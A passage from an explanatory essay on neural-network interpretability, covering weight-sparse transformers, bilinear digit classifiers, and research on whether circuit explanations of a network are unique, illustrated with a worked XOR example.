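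The score does not settle whether universality holds, because these experiments compare a network with earlier and later versions of itself, not with one trained separately. Random noise also looks nothing like a digit, so two classifiers could use the same stroke features on real digits and still score low because they treat noise differently. That sensitivity is useful for finding hidden triggers but less useful for judging whether two networks recognize a 7 in the same way.

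### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers at OpenAI took another approach in November 2025, keeping the usual design of a language model but removing most of its connections so that each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs to explain. The sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* have about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number kept starts at all of the weights and falls over roughly the first half of training. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each point.

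The team trained its models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests, each with two possible answers. For each test, an optimisation procedure searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a loss of 0.15 when every other node is fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A loss of 0.15 is equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, the circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

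One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to where the string ends. Removing these nodes from the full model ruins its performance, so they are necessary as well as sufficient.

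Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Two opening brackets in 10 symbols average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. If a nested list has two opening brackets in 40 symbols, the average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The full model did make this mistake on long lists. "Zoom In" had called for falsifiable predictions of this kind.

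The team chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Harder tests produced less tidy circuits, in which several nodes represented the same concept. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built for full matrices. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger eases this trade-off, but a year later Barez and colleagues still described keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved.

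### Do the small circuits describe the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on a model of children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting "he" or "she". Some nodes in the circuits for sensible tasks also changed meaning after pruning, including one that fired for female names in the pruned model and for male names in the full one.

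These results show that a circuit can be small and have a plausible explanation without being faithful to the network. They may exaggerate the problem for OpenAI's own circuits. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using their average values would have been more faithful. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning, not the sparse training. The OpenAI team also concedes that its circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Heimersheim applied to Casper's network.

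Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. One weight, for example, matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Averaged over ten samples of text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most of the nonzero weights still have no rule that reliably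 passes.

Deleting weights from a trained small classifier may not make it easier to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and then retrained what was left. The remaining weights fell into clearer groups, but the circuits for image classes, which averaged 15.0% of the nodes in the original network, were slightly larger after pruning. OpenAI's models had far fewer weights and were sparse for much of their training, so either difference might explain why the results differ.

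Another option is to limit how many neurons fire. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only the eight most active pass on a value. In an automatic test, a language model described a neuron and then used the description to predict when the neuron fires. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a model of the same width without the limit, where guessing gives 50%. Adding neurons helped much less than limiting how many fire.

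### What they can reveal about ordinary networks

All these networks were built to be readable, so they show what training can produce under special conditions, not what it produces in an ordinary classifier. Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse models, partly agrees with this objection. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need for special training "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because the training makes the circuits clean. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a complement to the study of ordinary networks.

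Sparse and ordinary models may share circuit motifs, in which case the sparse models, which are easier to read, could show researchers what to look for in ordinary ones. Some evidence supports this. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, as they would if they counted brackets the way the sparse model's circuit does, but they could have failed for other reasons. The team also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect. Since the sparse model had learned to match the ordinary one, these edits don't show that ordinary models form such circuits on their own.

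Korznikov and colleagues compressed their readable layer into an ordinary one. Each neuron in the compressed layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing, but the result shows only that a network can store readable features this way. Ordinary networks may also be less opaque than the objection assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a language model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features.

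Advocates of bilinear layers have a more practical reply, which is to use them in place of ordinary layers. In small language models, bilinear layers performed as well as a gated form of ReLU when both had the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function during further training, which raised the loss by about 0.05. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that bilinear networks are worth having as test beds even if they never become widely used.

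The bilinear digit classifier helps narrow down why small networks are hard to read. It has few layers, no convolution and the same repetitive digits as training data, yet many of its main features are clear, so none of those three conditions is enough by itself to make a digit classifier unreadable. But comparing it with an ordinary classifier changes the method of analysis as well as the network. An ordinary classifier might contain equally clear stroke features that nobody can extract, because ReLU leaves no single matrix to decompose.

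To test whether the eigenvectors of a bilinear network can describe a particular classifier and not just the digits, one could train the bilinear network to copy the ten logits of an ordinary digit classifier instead of the correct labels. Its eigenvectors would then predict which altered digits the ordinary classifier should misread, such as a 5 with its top stroke bent upwards. They would describe that particular classifier if it made the predicted mistakes and a second classifier, trained from different starting weights, made different mistakes that its own bilinear copy predicted.

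## Uniqueness: several circuits for one small network

Two researchers who decompose a bilinear digit classifier should get the same eigenvectors, because the classifier has one matrix for each digit. But in an ordinary network, they could choose different neurons and weights as the circuit and each find that their own circuit gives the right answers.

The second claim of "Zoom In" seems to rule out several circuit explanations for the same network. Everyone who studies a network sees the same weights, and the comparisons with studying an organism and recovering a compiled program suggest that there is one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) know of no paper on circuits that states this assumption, but they see it in phrases such as "the curve circuit" in *Curve Circuits*. They borrow a term from statistics and call explanations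 identifiable if the usual tests leave only one candidate.

### XOR computed twice

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each true (1) or false (0), and four hidden neurons in two halves:

first half = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

second half = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

output = ½ × first half + ½ × second half

The answer is "true" if the output is above 0.25.

| a | b | First half | Second half | Output | Output of either half alone |
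|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either half alone gets every answer right, but the two use different algorithms. In the first half, one neuron fires if at least one input is true, and the other cancels its effect if both are. In the second half, one neuron fires when only a is true, and the other when only b is true.

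Of the 16 ways to keep or delete four neurons, six get all four answers right. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single out one, because each half works with two neurons and no single neuron is enough.

### Three tests of an explanation

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. It is zero for both halves.

A mapping translates the values of neurons into the variables of an algorithm. In the first half, ReLU(a + b) can be 0, 1 or 2. A mapping that reads 0 as false and anything higher as true translates it into "a or b", and translates ReLU(a + b − 1) into "a and b". A mapping is consistent if translating the neurons' values and then following the algorithm always gives the same result as letting the network finish and translating its output. For example, when both inputs are true, the algorithm "a or b, but not both" gives false,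 and the first half outputs 0, which also means false.

Interchange accuracy is a causal test. The researcher copies a neuron's value from one input to another, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and counts how often the network and the algorithm still give the same answer. Suppose the full network receives a = 1 and b = 0, but the researcher replaces the value of ReLU(a + b) with 0, its value when both inputs are false. The matching change makes "a or b" false in the algorithm, so the answer should be false. The network outputs ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, which counts as true. The network and the algorithm disagree like this for two of the 16 pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 87.5%. With the second half of the network deleted, the accuracy is 100%. The test can therefore reject an explanation of the full network even when the explanation has no circuit error.

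### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It has 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to keep or delete them. For the digit classifier with 300 hidden neurons, the number of ways has more than 71,000 digits.

They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 had no circuit error. They then searched each of these circuits layer by layer for consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates (operations such as AND and OR). They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for both algorithms. So the test that "a or b" failed in the invented example could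 not distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading. These figures are too low because the search skipped circuits that keep more than about 70% of the network.

Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Other changes to training were less effective at reducing the number of explanations. Training until the loss was very low slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of circuits. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had about seven times as many interpretations.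 Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

The largest network in the study told handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons each before the output. Méloux and colleagues could list circuits only for the narrow last part, where they found 3,209 that worked. Each of these, combined with the whole first part, gives a working circuit for the full classifier, so the full classifier has at least 3,209 circuits. But 0s and 1s are easy to tell apart, and the network has probably almost separated them by the time it has reduced the image to three numbers. Much of the computation in the last part may just pass on the answer, which many different paths can do.

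### Prediction and control

Having several explanations may be harmless if each one lets people predict and change what the network does. In the invented XOR network, either half is enough for prediction, since both give the right answer for every input, but neither is enough for control. Someone who knows only the first half would expect deleting ReLU(a + b) to make the network answer "false" to every input, but it still gets every answer right. Someone who knows only the second half would expect deleting ReLU(a + b − 1) to change nothing, but the network then answers "true" when both inputs are true. Predicting the effect of every edit requires an explanation that covers both halves.

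Researchers can also change a model's behavior predictably without understanding much about how it works. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model about capital cities and set 12 chosen neurons to zero. This shrank the right answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for any such question, and Yavuz found no sign that they held information about a particular city.

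In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The models preferred "Simba" to "Scar" when Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asked only who the main character is. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Copying the whole group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions, and for 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The models were small and the questions few, but the results show that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique set of responsible neurons.

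Settling for usefulness would also give up the aim of "Zoom In" to produce findings that are true.

### Stricter criteria

In the XOR example, stricter tests leave only one circuit. If a circuit has to reproduce the network's output of 1, not just the answer "true", both halves fail because each outputs 0.5. They also fail a swapping test in the style of causal scrubbing. If the half that supposedly doesn't matter takes its value from another input, the output for two false inputs can be 0.5, which is wrong. Only the full network passes, so the unique explanation has to include every part of it.

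Large models show a similar effect, though a weaker one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". Using a search that penalized reusing connections, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were right every time. The two shared 96 connections, about twice as many as chance would produce. With another search method and no such penalty, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. When the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, and not just choose the right name, the overlap rose to 34.0%, which still left several different circuits.

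Asking for a minimal circuit is less helpful than it sounds, because "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by XOR:

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0

The repeated components cancel, so the output is x₂. The first three components are enough, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which works alone, so a method that removes one component at a time would stop too early. The second and fourth components also form a working circuit, and neither works without the other. Only a search for the smallest circuit singles out the first component, and in the two-half XOR network even that search finds more than one smallest circuit.

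A good criterion must also limit how researchers translate neurons into variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task, under technical conditions such as every layer keeping all the information about the input. They also tested a flexible translation on a network with hidden layers of 16 neurons, whose task was to compare two pairs of inputs. Interchange accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network was untrained, and it reached 100% for untrained language models on the task with names, so much of the algorithm must be in the translation.

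"Zoom In" avoids the worst of this by defining features as directions, which allows only linear translations. In support of that limit, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But it also cites small recurrent networks that do, so the restriction may be less safe for small networks than for large ones.

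### What a stability guarantee covers

Another complaint about circuits is that they change when researchers use slightly different examples to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. To find the circuit for a class such as "African crocodile", they start with 50 photographs and delete each one with probability 0.6. They run an existing search method on the rest, repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions, and keep the channels that the method selects reliably. If p is the probability of deletion and τ the share of runs in which a channel must appear, the chosen channels stay the same after any

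r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

changes to the set of examples. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. For GPT-2 it covers up to 59 changes, but with p = 0.99, which leaves about one of the 100 example prompts in an average run.

The certified circuits in ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, kept about a third of the channels and labelled 95% of their class's photographs correctly. Uncertified circuits labelled 83% correctly and the full network 78%. On photographs selected to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. These scores overstate how well the circuits classify, because each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, and a circuit that gave every photograph that label would score 100%.

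A search can also be stable without its result being unique. A search of the XOR network that always tries to delete the second half first will return the first half, whatever the order of the examples, even though the second half works just as well. Anani and colleagues guarantee that one search method will keep giving the same result, which makes the result easier to reproduce but doesn't rule out other circuits.

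### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were. The circuits differed between rare and common words, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

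The tests might have been unable to detect a difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, one for copying and one for recalling memorised pairs. This time, the same methods found separate mechanisms. This makes their main result more convincing, although it may not apply to other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven aspects of the analysis, reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

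### Combining kinds of evidence

Several tests together might be enough even if no single test is. An ablation that changes the network's answer, for instance, shows that a part matters but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers first ask whether a neuron, a circuit or something else is the right thing to study. They should then find out, in order, whether the network uses the information it holds, what each part does with it, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same in other networks.

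One of their examples, from neuroscience, closely resembles the XOR network. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. These results show that the sides are partly redundant and can restore each other. In the XOR network, deleting either half alone leaves all the answers correct, while deleting both makes every answer "false". Someone who deleted only one half at a time might conclude that neither half matters.

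This approach correctly describes the XOR network as running two algorithms side by side. It's less clear how it would apply to the 85 circuits in the trained network. Hu and colleagues ran no experiments, and their principles provide no way to choose between explanations that pass every test. The work on curve detectors already combined many kinds of evidence, including a handmade replacement. Deliberately searching for a rival circuit that passes the same tests would strengthen the case for its explanation.

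### Are Boolean tasks too permissive?

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has to be right in only four cases, which inflates the number of readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network. In one reading, the final neuron computes "not A" from the two neurons before it, A and B. In another, it computes "B and not A". The two readings differ only when A and B are both false, which never happens in this network.

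If two readings count as the same when they give every neuron the same truth value for each of the four input combinations, the 24 shrink to six. Even these six describe the same behaviour. Each hidden neuron takes three levels, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are true, and the readings round these levels to true or false in different ways. One explanation with three-valued variables would cover them all. For this circuit, the disagreement comes from requiring explanations to use logic gates. But this doesn't explain why the same network had 59 perfect circuits.

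It also doesn't explain the overlapping and separate circuits in language models, whose tasks have far more possible inputs. Part of that variety may come from treating several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit for one variant may work poorly on another. If a digit classifier recognises 7s with and without a crossbar in different ways, it may need two circuits for 7, both of them correct.

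### Large networks

Large networks should have many more working circuits, and Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If each connection adds roughly a fixed amount to the score for an answer, a circuit's score is the sum of the amounts it keeps. The number of possible selections of connections grows so fast with depth and width that some very different selections must have nearly equal sums. Those selections give the same answer, provided the answer doesn't depend on a tiny difference in score. The XOR network also needs this tolerance, since neither half would work alone with a cut of 0.75 instead of 0.25. The proof assumes that contributions add up approximately, which ReLU and attention don't guarantee.

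Large networks also learn many tasks, and in the experiments with logic gates, learning more tasks reduced the number of explanations. But the number stopped falling at four gates, while adding three neurons per layer multiplied the median number of explanations by more than 20,000. In large networks, the larger search space will probably increase the number of explanations more than the additional tasks reduce it.

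More circuits need not mean more disagreement about the algorithm, as the copying task showed in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. How consistent the circuits are also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, are consistent within a task but hardly differ between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent. A large network may therefore have a fairly stable coarse description but no single correct list of neurons.

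Small networks make it possible to find competing circuits and test them against each other. The digit classifier with ten hidden neurons has only 1,024 possible selections of those neurons. A researcher could list every selection that preserves the classifier's answers, then look for two that give different predictions about the effect of the same edit to the full network.
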